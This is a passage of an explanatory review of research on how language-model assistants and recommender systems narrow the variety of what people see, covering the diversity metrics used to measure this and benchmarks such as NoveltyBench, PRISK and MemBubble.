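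A good part of this similarity comes from answering the same question in the same sort of prose. Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they are a poor baseline because they mostly answered different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) obtained the answers of 43 of the models and looked at pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers told ideas apart. In one of Jiang, Chai and colleagues' tests, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8. That is about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so the answers are more alike than they would be if each expressed a different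 idea.

The Hivemind data also lack answers from people. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample, from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors for time involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus and may do so nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on output diversity, does cite a comparison with people for essays. It found that each additional model-written essay adds less variety to a collection than an additional human-written one, and that the gap grows as the collection does.

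It is harder to say whether averaged preferences cause the convergence. Jiang, Chai and colleagues had 25 people rate each of a set of answers, and the raters often disagreed about which was better. Reward models matched the human ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher for no good reason, training will push the assistant towards that answer. This could plausibly cause convergence, but the researchers did not test whether it affected what the models wrote, and they suggest other possible causes, including shared training data. The review offers some evidence that training on human feedback contributes. Essays that people wrote with the help of a model trained this way were less varied than essays written with a "base" model, which has learned only to continue text.

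### Essays that turn neutral

If everyone's assistant has the same habits, people who write with one may start to sound alike and perhaps argue alike. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with it, including 12 who refused to let it write any of the essay. The rest relied on it heavily.

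Another language model classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the group with no model, a relative increase that would turn a share of 20% into about 34%. Heavy users also described their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. Those without a firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more inclined to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one without it. Light users' essays resembled those of the control group, which is equally consistent with this explanation and with heavy use making essays more neutral.

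Abdulhai and colleagues' other experiment avoids the problem. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. The researchers had three models revise the same drafts using the same feedback, so the only difference was who did the revising. Students made small changes that took their essays in various directions. The models made larger changes that mostly took the essays in the same direction, into an area of the embedding space where no student's essay had been.

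This happened even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which turns a doubt about the technology into a question of timing. The editing experiment is the better evidence that a shared assistant makes different people's writing more alike.

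Personalisation looks like a natural remedy for this. *PersonaMail* (2026) argues that a generic assistant erases the humour, informality and cultural references a particular writer would have used, and presents an email-drafting system that tries to learn them. A model should reproduce the user's views and style when it drafts text that goes out under her name, but doing so is more troubling when she asks it to inform her about a subject. Abdulhai and colleagues tested only models without profiles, so their results don't show how well personalisation would work for either purpose.

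### More variety between people, less for each of them

The complaint about averaged models is mainly that they reduce across-user diversity by giving different people the same thing. Fixing this can leave the range of outputs each person sees unchanged, or shrink it, as the earlier example with two users suggested. Gârbacea's 60/40 split makes it possible to quantify this. Suppose every answer is either direct or full of caveats, and each user prefers one of the two.

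| What the assistant does | Within-user (bits) | Across-user (bits) | Pool (bits) | Answers in the style the user prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct with everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Direct with everyone 75% of the time | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 55% |
| Uses each user's preferred style 95% of the time | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Always uses each user's preferred style | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 100% |

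From the second row to the third, personalisation makes the pool more varied and many more answers suit the people who get them, but the variety that the average user sees drops by about two thirds. Personalising the completely uniform model in the top row can't reduce anyone's range, so how much personalisation can narrow what people see depends on how uniform today's models already are for a single user. Judging by the Hivemind figures, they seem fairly uniform but still some way above 0 bits.

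Nobody needs variety in how many caveats an assistant uses. But the same arithmetic applies when the two kinds of answer are arguments for and against a policy, and losing variety matters more in that case.

*Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) found that more varied personas, descriptions of imagined people placed in the prompt, went with more varied answers. This supports the claim that personalisation can make answers less uniform, at least across all the answers together. But a real user has one profile and gets the answers that go with it. Tan and colleagues compared answers with and without memory, and found widespread reductions in variety with memory across models and tasks.

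### Bounded personalisation

Kirk and colleagues had left open how far personalisation should go. Gârbacea's proposal, "bounded personalization", sorts an assistant's behaviour into three tiers:

- **Free to adapt:** style, tone, length, format and the level of expertise that the assistant assumes.
- **Adapt only with safeguards:** value-laden or sensitive topics, emotionally charged situations and vulnerable users. Users should be able to see what the system has inferred about them, and to contest or override it.
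- **The same for everyone:** factual accuracy, information that matters for safety, and anything that could harm other people.

The guiding idea is that an assistant can adapt its behaviour to the user only where that behaviour mainly affects the user. This seems sensible as a rough guide for developers, and it would stop an assistant from telling a user that a false belief is true because she likes to hear it.

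It is less clear that the tiers would prevent narrowing. Gârbacea lists "emphasis", along with style and tone, as something that can adapt. Two people who ask about nuclear power could therefore get answers that pass a test of factual accuracy, one about emissions and the other about cost overruns, each matching what the reader already thought. Nuclear power is presumably a value-laden topic, so the middle tier's safeguards would apply, but letting users inspect and correct their profiles does little for someone whose profile is correct.

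The case for moving away from averaged preferences draws partly on Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from voting theory. Suppose one user ranks answer styles short, detailed, cautious; a second ranks them detailed, cautious, short; and a third ranks them cautious, short, detailed. Majorities then prefer short to detailed, detailed to cautious, and cautious to short, so the group has no consistent ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options without regard to the others, and giving no single person all the power.

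Gârbacea uses the theorem only as "conceptual motivation", and says that its formal conditions do not carry over to reward models. Those models assign numerical scores, and averaging scores can't produce a circular ranking. Gârbacea reasonably concludes that every way of combining preferences favours someone. But this does not imply that a model trained on pooled preferences must give narrow answers, since its developers could train it to offer a mix. Nor does it imply that a personalised model would give any user a wider range.

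Gârbacea also says that personalisation helps people with minority tastes without making things worse for the majority, and cites improvements of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised models. Its tasks include predicting which paper a researcher would cite and writing a news headline for a given user. A high score shows that a model can predict what fits a user's past, but its answers could still be narrow, as with an accurate reward model. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), which proposes a method for LaMP tasks, leaves output diversity to future work and warns that a personalised model should not collapse into one narrow pattern when a user has several plausible tastes.

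People don't always prefer the personalised answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators preferred the answer that used memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9%. When the researchers instructed models to use memory aggressively, annotators preferred the answer without it 49.3% of the time. Memory helped GPT and Claude but hurt Gemini. The researchers had selected cases where memory made a substantial difference to the answer, so these percentages don't describe everyday use, but they suggest that personalisation can make answers worse for users.

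To keep users from seeing only what they like, Gârbacea would have the system satisfy preferences as far as possible while also maintaining a minimum of diversity, and calls the tension between the two "resolvable through multi-objective optimization". In symbols, for an answer y and a user u with reward model r, the aim would be to

maximise E[r(u, y)] subject to D ≥ d

where D is some measure of diversity and d is the minimum. Writing down such a problem is easy. The paper does not define D, choose a value for d or report an experiment that tests whether the approach works.

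The constraint's effect depends on what D measures. If D measures the variety in the pool, the third row of the table scores better than the second, and a developer could meet the constraint while narrowing what each user sees. If D measures within-user diversity, holding every user in the example to at least 0.81 bits would mean giving each of them the style they don't want about a quarter of the time. That would be silly for the sake of variety in caveats. It might be justified for variety in political arguments, but D would then have to distinguish a new argument from a reworded old one.

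## How diversity is measured

A rule that sets a minimum level of diversity, like the one Gârbacea proposes, needs a way to measure diversity. Researchers have proposed many measures, which often give conflicting results. An update to a recommender can add genres to a user's feed and still leave out the films she would most have wanted, so two studies of the same system can reach opposite conclusions about narrowing if they use different measures.

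### Counting categories

The simplest measures sort a recommender's items into categories, such as film genres, and count them. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, list three in current use. Category coverage is the share of the catalogue's categories that appear in the user's list:

coverage = categories in the list / categories in the catalogue

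Top-1 share is the proportion of items in a list that belong to its most common category. Normalised entropy is the entropy of the list's categories divided by a reference value.

Suppose a catalogue has 20 genres and a user gets ten films. One list has two films from each of five genres. Another has six romances and one film from each of four other genres. Both lists cover 25% of the genres, but the top-1 share is 20% for the first and 60% for the second. Their entropy also differs, at 2.32 and 1.77 bits. Dividing by 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 genres, gives 0.54 and 0.41.

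According to Feng and colleagues, Piao and colleagues divide each user's entropy by a term specific to that user in their work on information cocoons. If that term were the user's own widest range in the past, someone who had only ever seen an even mix of romance and comedy would score 1. Someone whose feed had shrunk from 4 bits to 2 would score 0.5, despite still seeing twice as much variety as the first person. Such a score can show how one person's feed changes, but it's a poor way to compare people.

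All three measures also treat any two categories as equally different. A list split evenly between romance and romantic comedy has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does one split evenly between romance and war documentaries.

### Distances between items

Intra-list distance (ILD) avoids this problem by giving every pair of items its own distance, usually from 0 for identical items to 1 for completely different ones. It is the average distance over all pairs in a list of n items:

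ILD = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ d(i, j), summed over each pair once

Ziegler and colleagues introduced intra-list similarity, the reverse of this measure, in 2005. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls both measures foundational.

Because ILD averages the distances between pairs, it can be higher for a polarised list than for an evenly spread one. Suppose ten opinion articles are placed on a line from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right). If five are at each end, 25 of the 45 pairs have a distance of 1 and the other 20 have a distance of 0, so ILD is 0.56. If the ten articles are evenly spaced along the line, ILD is 0.41, although the reader sees ten positions instead of two.

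ILD also depends on how one defines distance. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) point out in *RADio* that a distance could reflect different sources or viewpoints, but that in practice researchers mostly compare words or embeddings. In the extended version of the paper (2024), they tested several recommenders on data from Microsoft News, using a distance based on which words the articles contained. Four personalised recommenders all scored between 0.98 and 0.99, near the maximum of 1. Articles on the same subject often use different words, so almost any two articles looked unrelated. An auditor with only these scores might conclude that all four systems were about as varied as a news feed can be.

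### Matching the user's history

Calibration, which Harald Steck proposed for recommender systems in 2018, is about proportions. If 30% of what a user watched was action, about 30% of the recommendations should be action. Let p(c) be the share of category c in the user's history and q(c) its share in the recommended list. The usual score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

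KL = Σ p(c) ln[p(c) / q̃(c)], where q̃(c) = (1 − α)q(c) + αp(c)

A score of 0 means the proportions match exactly. The second formula mixes a small amount α of the history into the list, because the score would otherwise be infinite whenever the list lacked one of the user's categories.

Take a user whose history is 70% romance and 30% action, and who gets only romance. With α = 0.01, the smoothed shares are 0.997 for romance and 0.003 for action. The score is

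0.7 × ln(0.7/0.997) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.003) = −0.25 + 1.38 = 1.13 nats

A nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, equals about 1.44 bits. If one film in ten is an action film, the score drops to 0.15, so calibration mainly penalises a system for dropping an interest altogether. This is useful because a system that always picks the item a person is most likely to click tends to drop their minority interests first.

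The size of the penalty is partly arbitrary, though. With α = 0.001 instead of 0.01, the same all-romance list scores 1.82. Calibration scores from two studies are comparable only if both sets were smoothed in the same way.

A perfectly calibrated list can still be narrow. The hypothetical feed of cooking and politics items, described earlier, divided each day's items in proportion to the user's clicks the day before. Its divergence from those clicks was therefore 0 every day, while the entropy of the feed fell from 1 bit to 0.52. The user's recorded history reflects both her tastes and what the system showed her, and calibration can't separate the two. The score also doesn't measure variety within a genre, so it would be the same if all seven romances in a calibrated list of ten were about the same subject.

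### Diversity with a purpose

Researchers who work on news distinguish descriptive diversity, which is how much items differ, from normative diversity, which is how well the mix serves a social goal. RADio is a set of metrics for the second kind. Each one compares the distribution of some feature in the recommendations, Q, with its distribution in a chosen context, P:

- **Calibration** compares the topics (or reading difficulty) of the recommendations with those in the user's history.
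- **Fragmentation** compares the news stories that two users receive, averaged over many pairs of users.
- **Activation** compares how emotional the recommended articles are with how emotional the available articles are.
- **Representation** compares the mix of viewpoints in the recommendations with the mix in the available articles.
- **Alternative voices** compares the share of people from minority groups in the recommendations with their share in the available articles.

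Fragmentation is a kind of across-user diversity, while calibration concerns one user at a time.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues prefer the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence to the KL divergence. It compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, Jensen–Shannon divergence always lies between 0 and 1, and the RADio score is its square root. The all-romance list scores 0.41 without smoothing and 0.40 with α = 0.01, so the arbitrary constant α now has little effect.

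RADio also gives more weight to items near the top of a list, since readers often don't scroll down. Each item's weight is 1 divided by its rank, so in a list of ten, the first item has 34% of the total weight and the last has 3.4%. A recommender therefore can't get a good representation score by putting its only dissenting article at the bottom.

A high score means only that two distributions are far apart. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which uses the same metrics, notes that scores are not inherently good or bad. Whether a publisher should want a high or a low score depends on what it thinks news is for, and the RADio papers describe four models from democratic theory. In the liberal model, news serves each reader's own interests; in the participatory model, it prepares people to act as citizens; in the deliberative model, it promotes calm debate between viewpoints; and in the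 critical model, it challenges injustice and gives space to people whom the news usually ignores.

| Model | Calibration (topic) | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | low | high | – | – | – |
| Participatory | high | low | medium | as in the supply | medium |
| Deliberative | – | low | low | all views equal | – |
| Critical | – | – | high | the reverse of the supply | high |

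A liberal editor could call a calibration score a success because the topics match the reader's history, while a participatory editor would call the same score a failure because they would want the topics to depart from it. Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that there is "no single Golden Standard" for diversity.

Their results on Microsoft News also show why a single score should be compared with a baseline. They regard fragmentation as the metric closest to the idea of a filter bubble. The four personalised recommenders scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on it, but a recommender that picked articles at random scored 0.94. Two people who get random selections from a large supply of news will rarely see the same stories, so high fragmentation isn't evidence of personalisation.

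The quality of the labels also matters. To find alternative voices, the researchers used software to identify the people named in each article, and counted anyone it could not link to a Wikipedia page as a minority voice. This would include a white male passer-by and exclude a famous politician from an ethnic minority. The researchers acknowledge that the approach is "largely oversimplified". Most articles contained no such voice.

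### Sorting answers into classes

An assistant's answers don't come from a catalogue and have no genre labels, so a researcher first has to decide which answers count as different. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) groups answers into functional equivalence classes. Two answers belong to different classes only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are in the same class.

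NoveltyBench has 1,100 requests that should have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". The researchers wrote 100 of them and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. They judged 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and used 1,000 of these to train a small model to recognise equivalent answers. To sort a set of answers, the software takes them one at a time and compares each with a random member of every existing class. It puts the answer in the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. The score is the number of classes among k answers:

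distinct-k = number of classes among k answers

On the 100 pairs held back for testing, the classifier's accuracy was 79% according to the paper's main text and 71% according to the appendix. If it wrongly labels two equivalent answers as different, the software creates an extra class, so ten versions of one answer could easily end up in two classes.

Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers to each request from each of 20 models that were current in early 2025. GPT-4o's answers fell into 2.88 classes on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's into 1.76. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model they tested, had the highest average, 6.74. Within a model family, larger models usually gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

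A weak model can score well on distinct-k by giving many different bad answers, so NoveltyBench has a second metric that includes quality:

utility-k = [(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)] × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is a reward model's estimate of the i-th answer's quality, from 1 to 10. The term newᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The number p, set at 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another answer after each one. Ten answers of quality 10, all in the same class, score 2.24, while ten answers of quality 5, each in a different class, score 5. On this metric Llama 3.2 1B fell to 2.81, and another small model, Gemma 2 2B, scored highest with 4.63.

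Utility-k is fairer than a plain count, but it is based on the odd assumption that a user is just as likely to ask again after a perfect answer as after a useless one. Someone who wants one good dinner recipe and gets it the first time does not lose three quarters of its value just because the assistant would repeat it if asked again. The choice of p also affects which models look best. In the two model families whose sizes were public, larger models did better when p was 0, which counts only the first answer, but their advantage shrank as p rose.

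### How evenly the answers spread

Distinct-k doesn't register how evenly the answers spread, so Tan and colleagues also report class entropy in MemBubble. This is the entropy defined earlier, with the share pⱼ of the answers in class j in place of the probability of a single answer:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Ten answers can split in these ways, among others:

| Split of ten answers | Distinct-10 | Class entropy (bits) | Effective number of answers, 2ᴴ |
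|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9-1 | 2 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| 8-1-1 | 3 | 0.92 | 1.9 |
| 5-5 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 7-1-1-1 | 4 | 1.36 | 2.6 |
| 4-3-2-1 | 4 | 1.85 | 3.6 |
| All different | 10 | 3.32 | 10 |

The last column gives the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. The splits 4-3-2-1 and 7-1-1-1 both have four classes, but their entropies are 1.85 and 1.36 bits. Class count and entropy can also rank splits in opposite orders. An 8-1-1 split has more classes than a 5-5 split but less entropy.

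Two of the splits in the table come from a real case in MemBubble. Tan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna ten times to name a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. Without memory, it named the cellist Yo-Yo Ma seven times and three other musicians once each. When a memory system had access to a conversation in which the user praised the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny, the model named Metheny nine times out of ten.

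Diversity scores computed from different numbers of answers aren't comparable. An answer that a model gives 10% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being missing from a set of five answers, a 35% chance with ten and a 12% chance with twenty. Tan and colleagues tried all three sizes, and both metrics rose with the number of answers in every condition. A distinct-k of 2 from five answers may therefore indicate a more varied assistant than a distinct-k of 2 from twenty.

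Tan and colleagues also replaced NoveltyBench's classifier with a language model that groups all ten answers at once. They checked its groupings on 100 sets of answers using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. The index was 0.84 between two human annotators, and 0.76 and 0.79 between the model and each annotator. The model therefore agreed with the annotators slightly less than they agreed with each other, which is good enough for averages over a thousand requests but less so for a single request.

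### Partial similarity

Classes force a yes-or-no decision on pairs of answers that are somewhat alike. The Vendi Score, introduced by Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng, lets similarity vary by degree. It starts from a table K of the similarity of every pair among n answers, with 1 for an answer compared with itself. Let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n, which add up to 1 and summarise how strongly the answers cluster. The score is

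VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi Score gives an effective number of different answers. If every pair within a class has a similarity of 1 and every pair from different classes has a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues are the shares of the classes, and the score equals the last column of the table. Partial similarity gives intermediate scores. Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 have eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15 and a score of 1.53, compared with 1 if they were identical and 2 if their similarity were 0.

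The Vendi Score avoids a hard boundary between classes, but it depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request typically have an embedding similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. If ten answers express ten different ideas and each pair has a similarity of 0.7, their Vendi Score is only 3.2. The score is therefore safer for comparing two sets of answers to the same request than for estimating how many ideas one set contains.

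### What the user misses

None of these measures considers whether the missing answers would have been useful to the user. A vegetarian, for example, loses nothing when an assistant stops suggesting steak. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to measure the loss of useful options with a benchmark called PRISK. They combined 50 imagined users with 100 requests for advice, such as ways to earn extra income. For each request, they pooled the options from all the answers and removed duplicates. For each user, a language model then selected the set A of options that the user would find useful.

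If C is the set of options in the personalised answers and C₀ is the set in answers without personalisation, the main metrics are

Useful-Item Recall (UIR) = |C ∩ A| / |A|

Relative Coverage Rate (RelCR) = |C| / |C₀|

where the bars mean "the number of options in". UIR is the share of useful options that the user got. RelCR compares the length of the personalised menu with the length of the general one, and a value below 1 means that personalisation shortened it.

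RelCR and UIR can point in different directions, as one of the paper's examples shows. For one user and request, the pool had 13 options, all of which the language model rated as useful. The assistant offered five options without personalisation and six with it. RelCR is therefore 6/5, or 1.2, which suggests that personalisation widened the range of options. UIR is 6/13, or 0.46, which suggests that the user missed more than half of the useful options. But the unpersonalised answer included at most five of those 13 options, a UIR of no more than 0.38, so the user was probably better off with personalisation. A low UIR is evidence of harm from personalisation only if it is lower than the UIR of the unpersonalised answer.

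UIR also depends on how many options the judge counts as useful. For another request, with a pool of 39 options, two users each got 12 suggestions. The first user got seven of the 16 options judged useful to them, for a UIR of 0.44. The second got ten of 34, for a lower UIR of 0.29, even though more of the suggestions were useful. With 34 useful options, no answer with 12 suggestions could score above 0.35. Few people want 34 ideas for extra income, so an assistant that picks the best 12 may be doing its job well. When six people checked samples of the useful sets, their judgements matched the language model's 84% of the time on average, ranging from 71% to 97%.

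PRISK's third metric, the Attribute Exclusion Rate (AER), concerns who loses which options. For an option such as consulting work, it takes the proportion of people with some attribute who would have found the option useful but didn't get it, and subtracts the same proportion for everyone else:

AER = exclusion rate with the attribute − exclusion rate without it

Suppose an assistant leaves out consulting for 8 of the 10 users in poor health who could have used it, and for 12 of the 40 other users who could have. The AER is the difference between the two omission rates, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. This can reveal a stereotype that an average over all users would hide.

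The formula has a flaw, however, because it divides by everyone in the group, not just those who would find the option useful. Suppose an option is useful to everyone in one group and to 20% of everyone else, and an assistant leaves it out half the time regardless of who is asking. The exclusion rates are 0.5 and 0.1, so the AER is 0.4, even though the assistant treats everyone who would find the option useful alike. Dividing by the number of those people would make the difference zero. Wang and colleagues say that a large AER shows that the attribute causes the exclusion, but users in different groups may also differ in other ways, so a causal claim needs a test that changes only that attribute.

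### Room to leave

Critics and defenders of recommender systems disagree mainly about whether the user or the system causes a fall in variety, and measuring the fall doesn't show which. Feng and colleagues found in one simulation that telling users to explore changed the variety of their recommendations more than switching to a different algorithm did. They therefore propose measuring how much a user's recommendations broaden when she tries to broaden them.

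Their metric, Bubble Escape Potential (BEP), compares the same simulated users under two sets of instructions. Exploring users deliberately watch some films outside their tastes. Passive users rely on the system, start with its top suggestions, and then follow their tastes. In each round,

BEP = categories shown to exploring users / categories shown to passive users

with the number of categories in each user's list added up over all users. The final score is the average over the rounds. A score near 1 means that trying to explore makes little difference to what the system shows, and Feng and colleagues interpret a low score as a severe filter bubble.

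The test ran for eight rounds with 200 simulated users, and the recommender was retrained on their choices after each round. A language model played the users, whose tastes and habits were taken from the histories of real people in a film dataset and a book dataset. The simulated users' preferences matched those of the real people about 68% of the time. The simulated users were also easier to please, giving one star to 0.1% of films, compared with 5.6% for the real users.

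The more accurate of the six recommenders tended to have a lower BEP. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy by removing the last item from each real user's history and checking whether it appeared in the recommender's top 20. On the film data, TiCoSeRec succeeded for 25.7% of users and had a BEP of 1.24, while random recommendation succeeded for 0.1% and had a BEP of 1.35. The two recommenders that rely on the order of a user's recent choices, TiCoSeRec and Caser, were more accurate and had lower BEPs than the others. The researchers suggest this may be because such systems put more weight on recent behaviour and less on long-term interests.

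This is some evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and users' ability to broaden what they see, but six systems is a small sample, and random recommendation's score of 1.35 is puzzling. A recommender that ignores users should show explorers and passive users the same variety, which would give a BEP of 1. The most likely explanation is that the instructions also made exploring users more active, so they probably browsed more pages of recommendations and saw more categories. If so, every BEP score partly measures how much people scroll, and TiCoSeRec's 1.24 is best compared with 1.35. That comparison suggests the system partly cancels the variety that extra browsing would bring. When Feng and colleagues gave the users milder instructions, the scores fell to 1.05 for TiCoSeRec and 1.20 for random recommendation, so BEP also depends on how hard users try to explore.

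A deeper weakness of BEP is that, as a ratio, it ignores how many categories users see in absolute terms. A system that shows passive users two categories and explorers three has a BEP of 1.5. A system that shows passive users 12 and explorers 15 has a BEP of 1.25, so it appears to be the worse bubble, though even its passive users see four times as many categories as the first system's explorers.

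BEP stays the same when both groups' variety grows by the same proportion. Feng and colleagues present this as an advantage because the score then isolates how the system responds to behaviour. But a company could lower its BEP by showing passive users more variety, which most critics of filter bubbles would welcome. BEP is therefore informative only alongside the two counts used to calculate it.

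### What the formulas leave open

Someone has to choose the categories before calculating diversity. Vrijenhoek and colleagues repeated their calibration test with finer categories, splitting "sports" into American football, baseball and so on. The average divergence rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8, although the recommendations had not changed. Finer categories usually lower a list's coverage but can never lower its entropy in bits, so they can make the same feed look narrower by coverage and more varied by entropy.

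Classes of answers raise the same problem. Tan and colleagues' judge grouped the ten answers about a diplomatic event by musician, but the request was for someone to represent a country, so grouping them by country would be as reasonable. Two of the musicians were Nigerian, so this would reduce the number of classes from four to three and the entropy from 1.36 bits to 1.16. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a different test, asking a judge whether the second of two answers adds substantially new information, which can include new details. Two answers that recommend the same car for different reasons might well pass that test but fail NoveltyBench's.

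Researchers also have to choose the baseline they compare recommendations with. In the Microsoft News data, the "available" articles were those the site had already picked for each visit, rarely more than 20. If order is ignored, a recommender that displayed all of them would score a perfect 0 for representation, even if every article took the same side. *D-RDW* (2025), which tests a method for diversifying news, uses a dataset that mentions political parties unequally. It therefore aims for a large divergence from the data, whereas an editor who trusted the mix of available articles would aim for a small one.

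People seem to be the natural baseline for assistants, but the comparison depends on which people one asks and how often. When Zhang and colleagues asked eight members of their own team for the best car to buy in 2023, they got eight different cars. GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five answers printed in the paper. Any one of the eight people would probably have named the same car every time, so the model is narrow only when compared with a group. The choice of baseline therefore depends on whether a user wants a trusted adviser or a survey of opinion.

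A formula also can't determine which differences matter. A user who asks for a roll of a 20-sided die needs all 20 outcomes to be possible, while a patient who asks about a dose needs the same correct answer every time. Political news is harder, and *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) asks how much diversity would be "enough" there without treating the question as purely technical. Asking users doesn't fully settle the matter either. In PRISK, average UIR fell from 81% without personalisation to 40% with a profile and memory, but people's usefulness ratings fell only from 4.6 to 4.3 out of 5. The missing options may not have been very useful, or the raters may not have noticed their absence.

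## Whether memory and profiles narrow an assistant's answers

In 2026 researchers published four benchmarks that test how an assistant uses stored information about the user. Three of them measure some form of variety in answers with and without that information. In all three, every model tested gave less varied answers with it. The size of the drop is much less certain, and so is whether users lose anything by it.

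### The same request, with and without memory

Tan and colleagues built MemBubble to find out whether a stored preference affects requests that don't call for it. They took real chatbot conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. One language model picked out preferences that users had expressed, and others checked them against the users' words. The researchers then split each preference into a category and a scenario. In one example, a user prefers Python for writing functions that run on Amazon's cloud service, so the category is programming languages and the scenario is cloud functions. A model that saw both, but not the word "Python", wrote a request in the same category for a different scenario, such as naming a language to teach in an introductory high-school class. Python is a natural answer to that request, but so are several other languages.

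The benchmark has 1,000 such requests. The researchers gave each one a history by shuffling the conversation that contained the preference among up to 50 unrelated conversations in the same language. Six models then answered every request ten times under each of seven conditions. The table reports class entropy, which measures how evenly the ten answers spread over different kinds of answer.

| Condition | What the model gets besides the request | Mean entropy (bits) | Average change |
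|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | nothing | 1.19 | – |
| Full history | every past conversation | 1.19 | +2.4% |
| MemoryOS | pages of past dialogue and notes on the user | 0.92 | −21.8% |
| NaiveRAG | the five most similar past conversations | 0.90 | −22.8% |
| MemoryBank | three dialogue extracts or summaries, and a portrait of the user | 0.71 | −39.6% |
| A-Mem | five linked notes | 0.70 | −39.9% |
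| mem0 | ten short facts | 0.61 | −46.7% |

The last column averages the six models' percentage changes, so it can show a small rise even where the two means are equal. Across the five memory systems, entropy fell by 34.1% on average. All ten answers were of the same kind in about 34% of cases with a memory system, compared with about 6% without memory and 9.5% with the full history.

MemBubble tested only requests that drew varied answers, so they are not typical of what people ask. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna answer each candidate request five times without memory and kept it only if the answers had more than 1.4 bits of entropy, which means no answer came up more than twice. They drew new answers for the comparison, so luck in this pre-test doesn't explain the fall. The filter makes sense in an experiment about lost variety, since a request that always gets the same answer has none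 to lose. But memory could add variety to such a request, and the filter excluded those cases. The 34.1% is therefore an estimate for open requests with varied answers, and the average over everything people ask an assistant would probably be smaller.

The choice of GPT-5.6 Luna for the pre-test also matters, because the loss of variety depends on the model. Memory brought all six models down to similar levels, so those that started with more variety lost more. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave less varied answers than Luna to the same requests even without memory, at 0.76 bits, and lost the least variety when memory was added.

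### What extraction and retrieval contribute

The full history contains all the information available to the memory systems, including the preference in the user's own words, but it did not change average entropy. Having the preference in the prompt is therefore not enough to narrow most models' answers. Tan and colleagues conclude that how memories are processed plays an important part.

The full history changed entropy by close to zero on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception. Its entropy fell from 1.37 bits to 1.03, about as much as with NaiveRAG and more than with MemoryOS. Three other models gave more varied answers with the full history than with no memory, and GLM-5.3-flash's entropy rose from 1.14 bits to 1.36.

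NaiveRAG performs only the retrieval step of a memory system and skips extraction. It ranks unedited past conversations by similarity to the request and puts the top five in the prompt. Entropy still fell by 22.8%, so retrieval alone can narrow answers. mem0, which condenses conversations into short facts, cut entropy about twice as much.

The loss of context when a system extracts short facts from what the user said may not explain the difference, because the other systems don't fit that explanation well. A-Mem's notes keep the original text alongside generated descriptions, yet A-Mem narrowed answers far more than NaiveRAG did. MemoryOS adds notes about the user's persona but narrowed answers no more than NaiveRAG did.

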